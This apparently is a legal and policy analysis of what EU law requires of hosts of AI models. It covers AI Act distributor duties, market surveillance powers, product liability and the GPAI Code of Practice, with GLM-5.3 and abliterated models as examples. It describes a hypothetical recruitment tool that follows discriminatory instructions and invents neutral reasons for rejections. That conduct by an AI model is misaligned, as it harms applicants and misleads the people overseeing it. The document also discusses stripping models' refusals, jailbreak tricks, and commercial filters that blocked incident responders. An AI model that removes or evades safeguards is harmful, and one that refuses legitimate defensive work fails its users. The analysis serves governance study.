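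The order would very probably not bind the Frankfurt company. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a decision addressed to particular parties binds only them. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to address such orders to providers, and Article 101 allows it to fine only providers.

An order to Z.ai to withdraw the model would not be addressed to the hosts. The best argument that it would also cover them rests on the word "withdraw". The Act defines withdrawal as a measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. The definition mentions only systems, but if it applies to models by analogy, a withdrawal that leaves the model in every cloud catalogue has plainly not achieved its aim. At most, this is a good reason to expect Z.ai to ask the hosts to stop offering the model.

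How much Z.ai could achieve by asking depends on how it released the model. Anthropic and OpenAI supply their closed models to clouds under contract, and can normally stop the supply if the Commission orders a withdrawal. If GLM-5.3 carries the same MIT licence as its predecessor, Z.ai has no such control and could change the terms only for later versions. Article 93 is therefore less effective for a model that anyone can copy and strip of its refusals than for one whose developer controls access.

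A fine might not change this. National courts in the EU can enforce a Commission fine, but only against assets within their reach.

An order to Z.ai could still affect hosts. A repository that read the published decision would know that the Commission considers the model to be on the market in breach of EU law, which would greatly strengthen the argument that the file is illegal content under the DSA. That argument would not be conclusive, because the decision would be about Z.ai's duties, but a careful repository would block access from the EU. The argument would be much weaker if the Commission only ordered Z.ai to reduce risks.

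A cloud provider that chose the model for its own catalogue probably has no DSA exemption to lose, so it would have less legal reason to react. It might react anyway, because business customers dislike building on a model that the Commission wants off the market. A sensible provider would also reserve the right in its contracts to drop a model for legal reasons.

The Commission could send an order directly to a cloud company that had become a provider, for instance by bringing into the EU a powerful model whose developer had excluded that market.

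### Product law reaches hosts, but only for AI systems

The EU's general rules on dangerous products do allow orders to online intermediaries, and two provisions of the Market Surveillance Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, would suit this situation. Article 7(2) requires online service providers to cooperate with an authority, at its request and in specific cases, to remove or reduce the risks of a product offered for sale through their services. Article 14(4)(k) lets an authority require the removal of content about the product from a website or app, or the display of a warning, when there is no other effective way to eliminate a serious risk. If that does not happen, the authority can require an online service provider to restrict access to the site.

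An authority could use these powers to order a repository to block a page even if the repository had broken no rule. But the powers apply only to products, and Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends "product" to AI systems without mentioning models.

That looks deliberate, because the legislators did borrow from the Market Surveillance Regulation for models. The preamble to the AI Act, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of that regulation, such as the right to be heard, but the Act does not borrow the powers over online services in the same way. The Omnibus kept the distinction. According to its preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, the AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the AI *systems* it supervises, while its competence over models rests on Article 88.

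The same model can therefore be within reach or out of reach depending on how somebody has packaged it:

| What the host carries | Do the powers over online services apply? | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 weights in a repository | Very probably not | Nobody |
| A nudification Space on Hugging Face | Yes, if its developer acts commercially | A national authority |
| Z.ai's own chatbot, running on rented servers | Yes | The AI Office |
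| Another company's chatbot built on GLM-5.3, running on rented servers | Yes | A national authority |

The nudification Space is the easiest case. It breaks Article 5, and an authority could well regard the risk as serious. The authority would first try to get the developer to take the page down, and could turn to Hugging Face if the developer ignored it. Hugging Face might object that the duty to cooperate covers only products "offered for sale" and that the Space is free, but the provision on restricting access does not contain those words.

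A national authority that wants action against a system supervised by the AI Office has to ask the Office to act. The Omnibus gives the Office four months to say whether it will, which is a long time if people are using the system to carry out attacks.

If IONOS is right that its managed endpoint is an AI system, an authority can deal with the company directly as the system's provider and does not need the powers over intermediaries. Article 79 of the AI Act lets the authority order corrective action or a withdrawal when a risky system does not comply with the Act. But a text model without a filter usually does comply, so the authority would have nothing to correct.

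An authority could try to use Article 19 of the Market Surveillance Regulation against a cloud provider that sells an abliterated model known for writing browser exploits. Article 19 calls for the withdrawal of products that present a serious risk, and it does not expressly require a breach of the law. But the cloud provider seems to have the stronger argument, which is that the regulation does not apply where another EU law has more specific rules with the same aim. The AI Act has such rules, and its Article 82 allows action against a compliant system only if it is high-risk.

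## The distributor rule for high-risk systems: a duty that depends on knowledge

Article 24 of the AI Act can require a company that sells someone else's high-risk AI system to stop selling it, and sometimes to report it, based on what the company itself knows. The duty does not depend on an order from an authority, which is usually needed to make a host act. Article 24 is the closest rule in the Act to a duty for the host of an unconstrained model, but it covers only systems, not models.

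### Article 24 step by step

Article 24 will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A distributor must first check that the system carries the CE marking, with which a maker declares that a product meets EU requirements, and comes with a copy of the declaration of conformity and instructions for use. It must also verify that the provider has given its name and address and has a quality management system, and that any importer has identified itself, but it does not have to test the system.

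The duty to act begins when the distributor believes, or "has reason to consider", that the system fails the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The test is what the information in its possession suggests. A distributor therefore doesn't have to search for faults, but it can't ignore a test report that a customer has sent to its support desk. What it must do depends on whether it has already supplied the system:

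| Stage | What the distributor must do | Whom it must inform if the system presents a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before supply | Hold the system back until it complies | The provider or importer |
| After supply | Correct, withdraw or recall the system, or make sure that the provider, importer or another operator does | The provider or importer and the competent authorities, immediately |

A system presents a risk if it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If a system's only fault is a missing declaration, the distributor must stop selling it but probably doesn't have to tell anyone.

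Importers have stricter duties. They must check that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment and drawn up the technical documentation. If they find a risk, they must tell the authorities even before any sale.

A distributor must act on a well-founded suspicion, which is a lower threshold than the one at which a host loses its DSA exemption. A distributor that keeps selling the system also risks a fine. The *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* caps fines for breaching most operators' duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Under the DSA, a regulator can fine a host for neglecting a notice, but a host that examines the notice diligently and still leaves illegal content up risks losing only its exemption.

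### A recruitment tool on a cloud marketplace

Suppose a cloud company in Amsterdam resells business software through its marketplace. In January 2028 it adds a new tool, made by a company in Warsaw, that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The National Law Review lists employment among the high-risk uses whose rules start in December 2027, so the Amsterdam company is a distributor with all the duties in Article 24. It might not have those duties for an older tool, because the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market when those rules start only if their design later changes significantly.

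The required documents are complete and correct, and the company starts selling the tool. The CE marking gives the company limited assurance, because the makers of recruitment tools assess their own compliance without an outside body.

In March an employee notices in the documentation that the tool runs on an abliterated model. That alone does not oblige the distributor to stop selling the tool. The Act requires a high-risk system to have risk management, suitable data, logs, human oversight and adequate accuracy, among other things, but it does not require the system's model to refuse anything. The Warsaw company may have added its own controls around the model.

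The missing refusals are still relevant because the maker's risk management must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter telling the tool to leave out women likely to have children. An ordinary model might decline that instruction, but an abliterated one probably won't. A careful distributor would therefore ask the maker what prevents such misuse.

In May a customer sends the marketplace a test. It gave the tool 200 pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, along with an instruction to prefer local-sounding names. The tool obeyed each time and invented a neutral reason for the rejection. The maker has no convincing answer. The Amsterdam company now has reason to consider the tool non-compliant, and discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, so it must:

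1. stop selling the tool until the maker has fixed it
2. make sure that somebody corrects, withdraws or recalls the copies that existing customers use
3. tell the maker and the authorities immediately what is wrong and what anyone has done about it

The definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use. If the tool runs on the marketplace's own servers, the company can do that itself.

Adding a filter would be riskier for the company than switching the tool off. Under Article 25(1), a distributor that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A change is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance. If the company added a filter to make the tool compliant, the change could well meet that definition, so the company would do better to make the Warsaw firm add it.

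Suppose the Warsaw firm gets the abliterated model from a managed endpoint in Frankfurt, and the Frankfurt company receives the same test. The company does not sell the recruitment tool, so it is not the tool's distributor. It must have a written agreement with the Warsaw firm on information and technical help, but Article 24 does not stop it from serving the model to that firm or anyone else. Even if its endpoint counted as an AI system, the company would have no Article 24 duty, because a general-purpose endpoint is not normally high-risk.

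### Did legislators mean to leave hosts of models free?

A lawyer for the Frankfurt company would begin with the definition of a distributor, which covers AI systems but not models. Article 25(4), on suppliers to makers of high-risk systems, also supports the lawyer's case. The version in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts those who publish tools and components under an open-source licence, unless they are publishing a general-purpose model.

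Legislators therefore did consider companies that supply models for other people's systems, and they treated general-purpose models more strictly than other open-source components. But they required these suppliers only to cooperate with the system's provider. They had another opportunity to add duties when they banned nudifiers in 2026. The preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union explains that ban in terms of what providers and deployers must do, and adds no duties for those who host the tools.

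The omission may have been an oversight, especially in a chapter that legislators added late. Article 25(4) shows only that they considered suppliers of models for high-risk systems, and they may not have considered repositories or cloud catalogues. But the Frankfurt company does not need to prove that the omission was deliberate, because anyone who wants to impose a duty has to find it in the text.

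### The argument from the Act's purpose

The Court of Justice interprets EU law by its context and aims as well as its wording. Article 1 lists a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights among the Act's aims. A regulator could argue that this protection fails if a host is allowed to knowingly keep supplying a dangerous model whose developer is out of reach, and that the Court should interpret the Act in a way that makes the protection effective.

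Teichmann argues, more precisely, that duties should depend on a company's control over the AI, its ability to foresee harm, the benefit it gets from the AI, and its capability to act. On a managed endpoint, the host has all four. The Frankfurt company can switch the model off, has read the test, earns money from every token, and employs engineers who could run a filter. A company that rents out servers has much less control and may foresee very little.

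Teichmann also argues that when a developer gives up control of a model by publishing its weights, the burden shifts to whoever takes the model and deploys it. This is a good reason to give hosts duties, but a weaker reason to find such duties in the present Act. Under Article 1, the Act is also meant to support innovation and the internal market, and legislators have already decided how to balance its aims for each role they named.

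The argument from purpose is even weaker when it is used to justify a fine. In *Könecke* (1984), the Court of Justice held that a penalty, even a non-criminal one, needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A regulator could reply with *AC-Treuhand* (2015), in which the Court upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels, although the consultancy did not trade in the cartels' products. The Court relied partly on the need to make competition law fully effective.

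But the competition rule in that case bans anticompetitive agreements in general, without limiting the ban to companies active in the affected market. The definition of a distributor is limited to those who supply AI systems. To fine the Frankfurt company under Article 24, a court would have to read "AI system" as including a model and also ignore the requirement that the system be high-risk. That would rewrite the rule, so on fines the argument from omission is clearly stronger.

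The Act's purpose can still influence the meaning of words that are open to interpretation, for example, in deciding whether an endpoint is a system or when a distributor "has reason" to suspect a fault. The purpose might also matter in a claim for damages, where a national court must decide how a careful company would have behaved. A judge could treat Article 24 as an example of what EU law requires of traders who learn that a product is unsafe, but would not be bound by it.

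### Product liability

Claims for damages will soon become a more serious concern for hosts. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old rules on defective products for anything placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 made the start a day earlier. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date.

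The directive counts software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system should count as a manufacturer. If IONOS is right to call itself the provider of its Hub, it should therefore also count as a manufacturer.

A file of weights is harder to classify, because the preamble excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book, and weights do nothing until other software runs them. A court would probably still see them as part of the software, since they determine what it does.

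Unlike the AI Act, the directive defines importers and distributors in terms of products in general, so a host can be either one if a model is a product. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name on the product. Under the AI Act, putting its name on a model is not enough to make a company the model's provider.

| Company | Role for the model under the AI Act | Likely position under the directive |
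|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider | Manufacturer |
| Cloud selling a managed endpoint as its own service | Usually none | Manufacturer of the service |
| Cloud that first brings a non-EU developer's model into the EU | None, unless the developer excluded the EU | Importer |
| Cloud reselling a model already on the EU market | None | Distributor |
| Seller of an abliterated model | Usually none | Manufacturer |
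| Company renting out servers | None | Liable at most for a fault in its own service |

The one-third compute test does not prevent the seller of an abliterated model from counting as its manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and increases the risk. A seller could argue that abliteration is not a substantial change because every developer now foresees it. But a seller that offers the result under its own name, as Abliteration AI does, is probably the manufacturer anyway.

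When the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the person can sue a fulfilment service provider. This is a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch, a definition that fits parcels much better than model files.

If the injured person cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a similar rule applies to online marketplaces that make consumers think the product comes from the marketplace. A cloud provider that resells a Chinese model should therefore keep a record of where it got the weights.

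The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity, and publishing such software on an open repository does not normally count as commercial supply. This exemption protects hobbyists and probably repositories that merely pass on their work. A cloud provider that builds a free model into a paid service is not exempt, because a company that integrates a free component is liable for that component's defects.

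### Does it matter that the cloud knew?

Suppose a cloud provider sells a general chatbot that runs on an abliterated model. A customer asks how to make a stronger drain cleaner, the chatbot recommends a mixture that gives off poisonous gas, and the customer ends up in hospital. If the chatbot is defective and the cloud provider is its manufacturer, the provider has to pay compensation even if it was not at fault.

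This liability does not arise from knowing about the defect, and ignorance gives the cloud little protection. A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone at the time could not have revealed the defect. Once a competent tester has published the weakness, that defence is very hard to use, even for a cloud that never read the report. The directive therefore gives a manufacturer a reason to look for defects, whereas the DSA and Article 24 can leave a company better off if it learns nothing.

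A cloud provider also remains responsible for a product for as long as the provider can update it. If researchers find a new way around a chatbot's safeguards, the provider can't avoid liability just by showing that the chatbot was safe at launch. Warnings are not enough to make a defective product safe, and a contract cannot limit what the provider owes an injured person. A clause that calls the model "third-party content" therefore helps the provider only in disputes with its own customer.

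Knowledge matters more under national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. A cloud provider that received a warning about the drain cleaner and did nothing would look careless. Company emails may also be disclosed in court, because the directive lets a claimant with a plausible case demand relevant evidence. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product is defective, though the company may try to rebut that presumption.

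The directive poses less risk to hosts of models like GLM-5.3 than it may seem to, because it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. A bank that ransomware shuts down has no claim, though a person whose family photographs the ransomware destroyed might. The applicant whom the recruitment tool rejected also has no claim under the directive, because discrimination alone does not count as damage. They would have to rely on equality law.

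Someone injured in a cyberattack must also show that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. If the model is defective, the attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the maker's liability. But a tool is not defective merely because a criminal can use it, and security testers buy some of these models for their ability to write attacks.

The directive does not require cloud providers to refuse a model, but it makes an unconstrained model more expensive to sell to the general public, where a missing safeguard can injure the user. A company choosing models for its catalogue will have to consider both that cost and the price of a filter.

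### Should hosts of models have a similar duty?

The first argument for extending Article 24 is that regulators could supervise a few dozen hosting companies much more easily than everyone who uploads a model. Hugging Face is the main public repository, and a few large clouds sell access to many of the best-known models. GLM-5.3 is too large for an ordinary computer, so most people who want to use a model of that size depend on a host.

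Regulators can also find it hard to enforce orders against developers. If the Commission ordered Z.ai to withdraw GLM-5.3, it would mostly be unable to enforce the order. Product liability law offers a precedent, because the European Union made fulfilment service providers liable after they had taken over many of an importer's functions without fitting the old definition. Cloud providers that bring foreign models to European customers are in a similar position.

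However, adding "or general-purpose AI model" to Article 24 would achieve very little. The article works because the Act sets requirements for high-risk systems that a distributor can check a system against. The Act sets no safety requirements for an ordinary general-purpose model. A host would have to stop supplying a model whose developer had published no summary of its training data, but could keep supplying a well-documented model that answers every harmful request. The change would not affect most abliterated models, because nobody owes provider duties for them.

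Legislators would therefore first have to decide what safeguards a model needs, which is difficult even for experts. For example, GLM-5.3 usually refuses a direct harmful request but often complies when the user tries a simple trick, and it isn't obvious whether the law should treat its safeguards as adequate.

A vague standard would probably lead hosts to remove too much. A repository earns little or nothing from most of the free models it stores, while a fine could cost it 3% of its turnover. If it had to judge thousands of abliterated models one by one, the cheapest policy would be to delete them all, including those that researchers use. Letting uploaders appeal would help, but only when they cared enough to do so.

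People could also move elsewhere. Copies of a published model spread quickly, and a skilled attacker can rent servers outside the EU. But someone with no technical skill needs a ready-made service and may give up if the obvious ones refuse, so a duty on hosts would do more against casual misuse than against organised crime.

Customers' privacy is another difficulty. A cloud provider can learn a lot about a model from published tests without looking at what customers do. But if the duty depended on how people used the model, providers would have a reason either to read private requests or to avoid seeing any. Article 24 avoids part of this problem because it does not require a distributor to search for information, and a rule for models would need the same limit.

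### Checking customers instead of models

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that the US government require cloud providers to verify the identity of customers who use computing power above a certain threshold, as banks must do with their clients. Providers would also have to keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim consider this more precise than restricting chip sales, because a cloud provider can cut off access at any time.

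In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and other colleagues propose that cloud providers also verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. To protect privacy, providers would rely mainly on information they already have, such as how much computing power a customer uses and whether the pattern of use looks like training a model or running one.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. Industry groups objected that the checks would be costly and intrusive and would drive foreign customers to competitors abroad. Abliteration AI objects that identity checks are a poor guide to misuse. This objection suits a company that wants to avoid the checks, but it is partly right, because criminals can use stolen identities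 and an identity check may not distinguish a genuine security tester from a criminal.

These proposals also deal mainly with the development of very powerful models. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals takes far less computing power than any sensible threshold for frontier training, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also cover many ordinary businesses. Identity checks make more sense when a service sells offensive cyber capabilities, because they discourage people who need to stay anonymous and give the police a name to start with.

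### Defenders who need a less restricted model

Any rule would also have to allow for people who need a less restricted model to defend themselves. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first tried leading commercial models through their APIs. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

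The company then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to help work through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct what had happened and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on the company's machines, neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, cited the episode to argue that the guardrails had harmed defence and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese ones handle. It also reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models let them work without asking permission. Delangue has an interest in that conclusion because his business depends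 on open models.

In its own report, Hugging Face cautions that the experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model before an attack, and to make sure it is one they can run themselves. GLM-5.2 had not been abliterated, and the safeguards its developer gave it were loose enough to allow the work. The case shows that strict filters can hinder defenders, but not that defenders need models with every refusal removed.

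A badly drafted duty could do harm. For example, a rule that made repositories delete every model with weak safeguards might have left Hugging Face without GLM-5.2 in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so it would not have been affected by a rule that made managed endpoints filter dangerous requests from unknown customers. Vetted access for security teams would also help, provided they can get it before they need it.

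A workable duty for hosts would therefore probably have to depend on an official finding instead of the host's own judgement. The Commission could publish a decision that a particular model must leave the EU market. Companies that run managed endpoints or repositories would then have a fixed time to stop supplying it there, except for approved defensive and research use. Hosts could check a list of these models without reading anybody's traffic, and would have no reason to delete models that are not on it. The duty would cover copies in other companies' catalogues, which an order to the developer does not reach. It would still leave out most abliterated versions of ordinary models, unless legislators also decided what safeguards such models must have.

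## The Code of Practice: what it asks of model makers and could ask of hosts

A duty for hosts that depends on an official finding would need new legislation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is easier to change, because the AI Office can revise it with the companies that sign it. A company cannot sign it as a host, so the Code could affect hosts only through what model makers demand of them.

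### How the Code works

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice for general-purpose models. The Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Article 56 lets industry and other interested groups support the drafting, so cloud companies could take part in a revision.

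The Code, published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters. The Transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter deals with the provider's copyright policy. Both are for all providers and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and is only for the few providers whose models have systemic risk.

The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, found the Code adequate, so providers may rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they follow the Code. A provider that does not sign must explain how else it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Mätzler reads the AI Office's first requests as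 a sign that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to meet its three chapters in another way. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that have not signed it, such as Z.ai.

Signing the Code does not prove compliance with the Act. The preamble to the Omnibus, as published by the Council of the EU (2026), describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and states that they give no presumption of conformity. Companies get that presumption when they follow a harmonised standard for high-risk systems, but a court could still find a signatory in breach of the Act even if it keeps every commitment in the Code.

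The Act also allowed the Commission to impose common rules if the Code was late or inadequate, as the law firm Slaughter and May explained while experts were still drafting it. Those rules would have been binding, but they too would have covered only the duties of model providers.

### What the safety chapter says about hosting

In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues give hosts no role of their own. But several of the measures depend on what happens on a host's machines:

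| Part of the chapter | What the maker commits to | Where a host comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5 | Monitor the model after release, for example through privacy-preserving logs, reports of broken use restrictions or searches of software repositories | A managed endpoint has the logs, and a repository has the altered copies |
| Measure 4.2 | Hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risk is not acceptable | The host may be the one supplying it |
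| Measure 5.1 | Add safeguards that suit the way the maker distributes the model, such as filters, access for vetted users only or a delay before publishing the weights | Filters have to run where the model runs |
| Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 | Protect unpublished weights against theft | The weights may be in the host's data centre |
| Measure 9.1 | Tell downstream companies, users and other third parties how to report serious incidents | A host can use the same channel |
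| Measure 10.1 | Describe how AI systems integrate the model, as far as the maker knows | The host may know of systems that the maker does not |

Unlike Article 55, Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Once a maker publishes the weights of a popular model, somebody will almost certainly try to remove its refusals, and for GLM-5.3 an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. A signatory that released an equally capable model with systemic risk would have to show that its safeguards withstand such an attack or that the risk is acceptable without them. The chapter does not forbid open release, and its security commitments expressly end once the maker has published the weights.

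Those security commitments are the closest the Code comes to technical requirements for a host. The maker has to encrypt the weights, keep a register of every device and location where it stores them, and restrict physical access to the data centres that hold them. It also has to arrange background checks on contractors who could access the weights. If the weights are on another company's cloud, the maker can do much of this only with that company's help. But these measures protect against theft, and a host could follow them all while serving the model without any filter.

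A closed model is exempt from the Code's security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The release of GLM-5.3 may therefore have exempted some weaker closed models.

Measure 3.5 also normally requires the maker to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, for example through an API. If a cloud provider runs that API, it is hosting an unconstrained model so that evaluators can test how dangerous it is. A law that banned hosting any such model would need an exception for this testing.

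Signatories recognise in the chapter's preamble that cooperation with licensees and downstream companies "may involve" agreements to share information about systemic risk. A cloud provider that sells a closed model under licence fits that description. But no measure requires the model maker to sign such an agreement or to impose any particular safeguard on a host.

### Who has signed, and for which models

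By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM (Kroet, 2025). On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including those four as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Cohere. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission gives no reason for the shorter list, though signatories may withdraw at any time and new ones do not always appear immediately.

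Meta announced in advance that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), and it is still not on the list of signatories. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and all other Chinese developers are also absent, as are IONOS and Hugging Face. Hugging Face could probably sign for the small language models it has trained, but its signature would not cover the three million models its users have uploaded.

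Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in the same position. They run three of the largest clouds, but only providers of general-purpose models can sign, so they signed as makers of their own models. Whether the Code covers another company's model in their catalogues depends on who made it:

| Model in a cloud catalogue | Maker | Does a signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Yes, Anthropic's |
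| GPT-OSS on Bedrock and IONOS | OpenAI | Yes, OpenAI's, though the safety chapter applies only if the model has systemic risk |
| Grok on Foundry | xAI | Only for the safety chapter, and only if the model has systemic risk |
| Llama 3.1 405B on IONOS | Meta | No |
| Z.ai and DeepSeek models on Bedrock | Z.ai and DeepSeek | No |

One phrase in the Code could support a wider reading. Measure 1.1 requires a signatory's safety framework to reflect the models it is "making available on the market" as well as those it develops or uses. The Code's glossary adopts the Act's definitions, and Amazon makes Z.ai's models available in the Act's sense.

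The rest of the chapter supports the opposite reading. The framework is meant to keep the risks from signatories' own models acceptable, and the chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. "Making available" most naturally refers to the period after a signatory has released its own model. Amazon's signature therefore does not oblige it to assess or filter a Z.ai model on Bedrock.

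What Amazon learns as a host could still affect its commitments for its own models. A signatory must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risk no longer holds. Such grounds include a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model", and the signatory judges similarity from both private and public information. If criminals used a Z.ai model on Bedrock for a major attack, and Amazon had a comparable model with systemic risk, Amazon might have to reassess its own model, but the Code would not require it to do anything about the Z.ai model.

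### Why the Code cannot bind hosts directly

Articles 53 and 55 bind only model providers, and the Code explains how to comply with them. In July 2026 the European Commission still described the Code as guidance that neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. Under Article 56(2), codes should cover "at least" the duties in those two articles. That wording might permit a code that covers more, but it would not bind a host that did not sign it.

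A revised Code could add a commitment for model makers to obtain certain terms from hosts. Under Article 56(2)(d), codes should take account of how systemic risks can arise along the AI value chain, which includes hosts. Article 55 already requires makers to reduce risk, and the commitment would describe one way to do so.

The maker would put the terms into its hosting contracts and stop supplying any host that broke them. If the maker kept supplying such a host, the AI Office could ask why, and could fine the maker if it had failed to reduce the risk. The Office could not fine the host, because the host's promise would be to the maker.

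This would work only for models with systemic risk. Article 53 does not require safeguards, so the Code could not treat a filter as a way of complying with it. Even if Z.ai signed the Code, the safety chapter would apply to GLM-5.3 only if the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk or Z.ai chose to apply the chapter voluntarily.

### Three terms a maker could demand

A maker could require by contract that any cloud selling its model run a filter that customers cannot switch off. This is practical for a closed model because the cloud needs the maker's agreement to get the weights. The maker can check compliance by buying access as an ordinary customer and sending test requests. AWS's compulsory storage of traffic for Claude Fable probably results from a similar term. Anthropic has enough bargaining power to insist on one, but a small developer that depends on Amazon to reach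 customers may not. A commitment in the Code would help the small developer, which could tell Amazon that it had promised the AI Office to obtain the term.

For open weights, the maker could put the same condition in the licence. The Code already mentions changing a licence as a way of restricting a model. Adding the condition would not lose the maker the open-source exemption, because models with systemic risk do not qualify for it. The condition would be harder to enforce, because the maker often does not know who is running the model, and a host may have got the files from somebody who left out the licence. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, so the maker might have no claim against a host that never accepted its terms. A large European cloud would probably respect the condition, but a company that sells stripped models would have a strong reason to ignore it.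 Makers that release their models under the MIT licence impose no such condition on hosts.

A contract could also require the cloud provider to report misuse to the maker. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office explained to signatories how analysing a model's use after release can support their monitoring. When a cloud provider runs a closed model, it may be the only company that can see how the model is used. Measure 9.1 requires the maker to tell third parties where they can report serious incidents, and a contract could require the cloud provider to report them.

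A cloud provider could report the kind of misuse, the date and the number of accounts involved without handing over its customers' conversations. It could leave out names unless the law allowed it to share them. But a cloud provider that promises not to keep prompts or answers will have little to report. Some model makers may also prefer not to ask for these reports, because receiving one could start the Code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident.

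The maker of an open-weight model can only invite hosts to report misuse, for example by putting a contact address on the model card. It can do some monitoring itself, such as searching software repositories, which Measure 3.5 gives as an example. This is easy on Hugging Face because many uploaders tag their models as abliterated. The maker would find altered copies this way but would not learn what people were doing with them.

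The third term would oblige a cloud provider to withdraw a model when the maker asked. For a closed model, the contract could set a deadline, in hours, for ending the service, deleting the weights and confirming that no copy remained. The maker could use its register of locations to identify which providers to contact. Businesses with products built on the model would want more notice, so the contract would probably need a short deadline for emergencies and a longer one for ordinary retirements.

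The maker of an open-weight model can impose such a term only before publication. Z.ai could have attached almost any condition to GLM-5.3 during the two weeks before it published the weights. After that, if the licence is as permissive as GLM-5.2's, Z.ai could only ask hosts to cooperate. Whether and when to publish such a model matters far more than any contract with a host, and Measures 4.2 and 5.1 already cover that decision.

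### Reviews and proposals so far

The AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. There is no public sign that the review has started, or that anyone has formally proposed adding commitments about hosts. Signatories will be free to accept or reject an updated text, so if the AI Office pushed for strict hosting terms, some makers might refuse to sign again and show compliance in another way.

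The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines in detail Commitment 8 of the Code, under which a provider decides who in the company oversees, manages, monitors and checks systemic risk. The study interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers providers a checklist. It covers responsibility within the provider and does not address how a provider should divide responsibility with a cloud company that sells its model.

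Outside groups have also concentrated on model makers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, has asked for more guidance on identifying systemic risks and more detail on external evaluations. In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain call for full enforcement of the Code and for the EU to build the capacity to verify what model providers declare (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Verification could eventually involve cloud providers, since they hold records of computing power and use, but the summary mentions no duty for them. The nearest proposal, from Shultz and colleagues, is for due-diligence duties for hosting companies, but it concerns deepfakes and would need legislation.

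### Code, Guidelines or legislation

The European Commission distinguishes the two documents by their function. The Guidelines explain who has the duties of a model provider, while a code of practice describes measures that a provider can take to fulfil them. Some changes would need neither document, and others would go beyond both:

| Change | What it would take | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Makers put safety terms in their hosting contracts | AI Office guidance on the present Code, or a revised Code | Reaches only signatories whose models have systemic risk |
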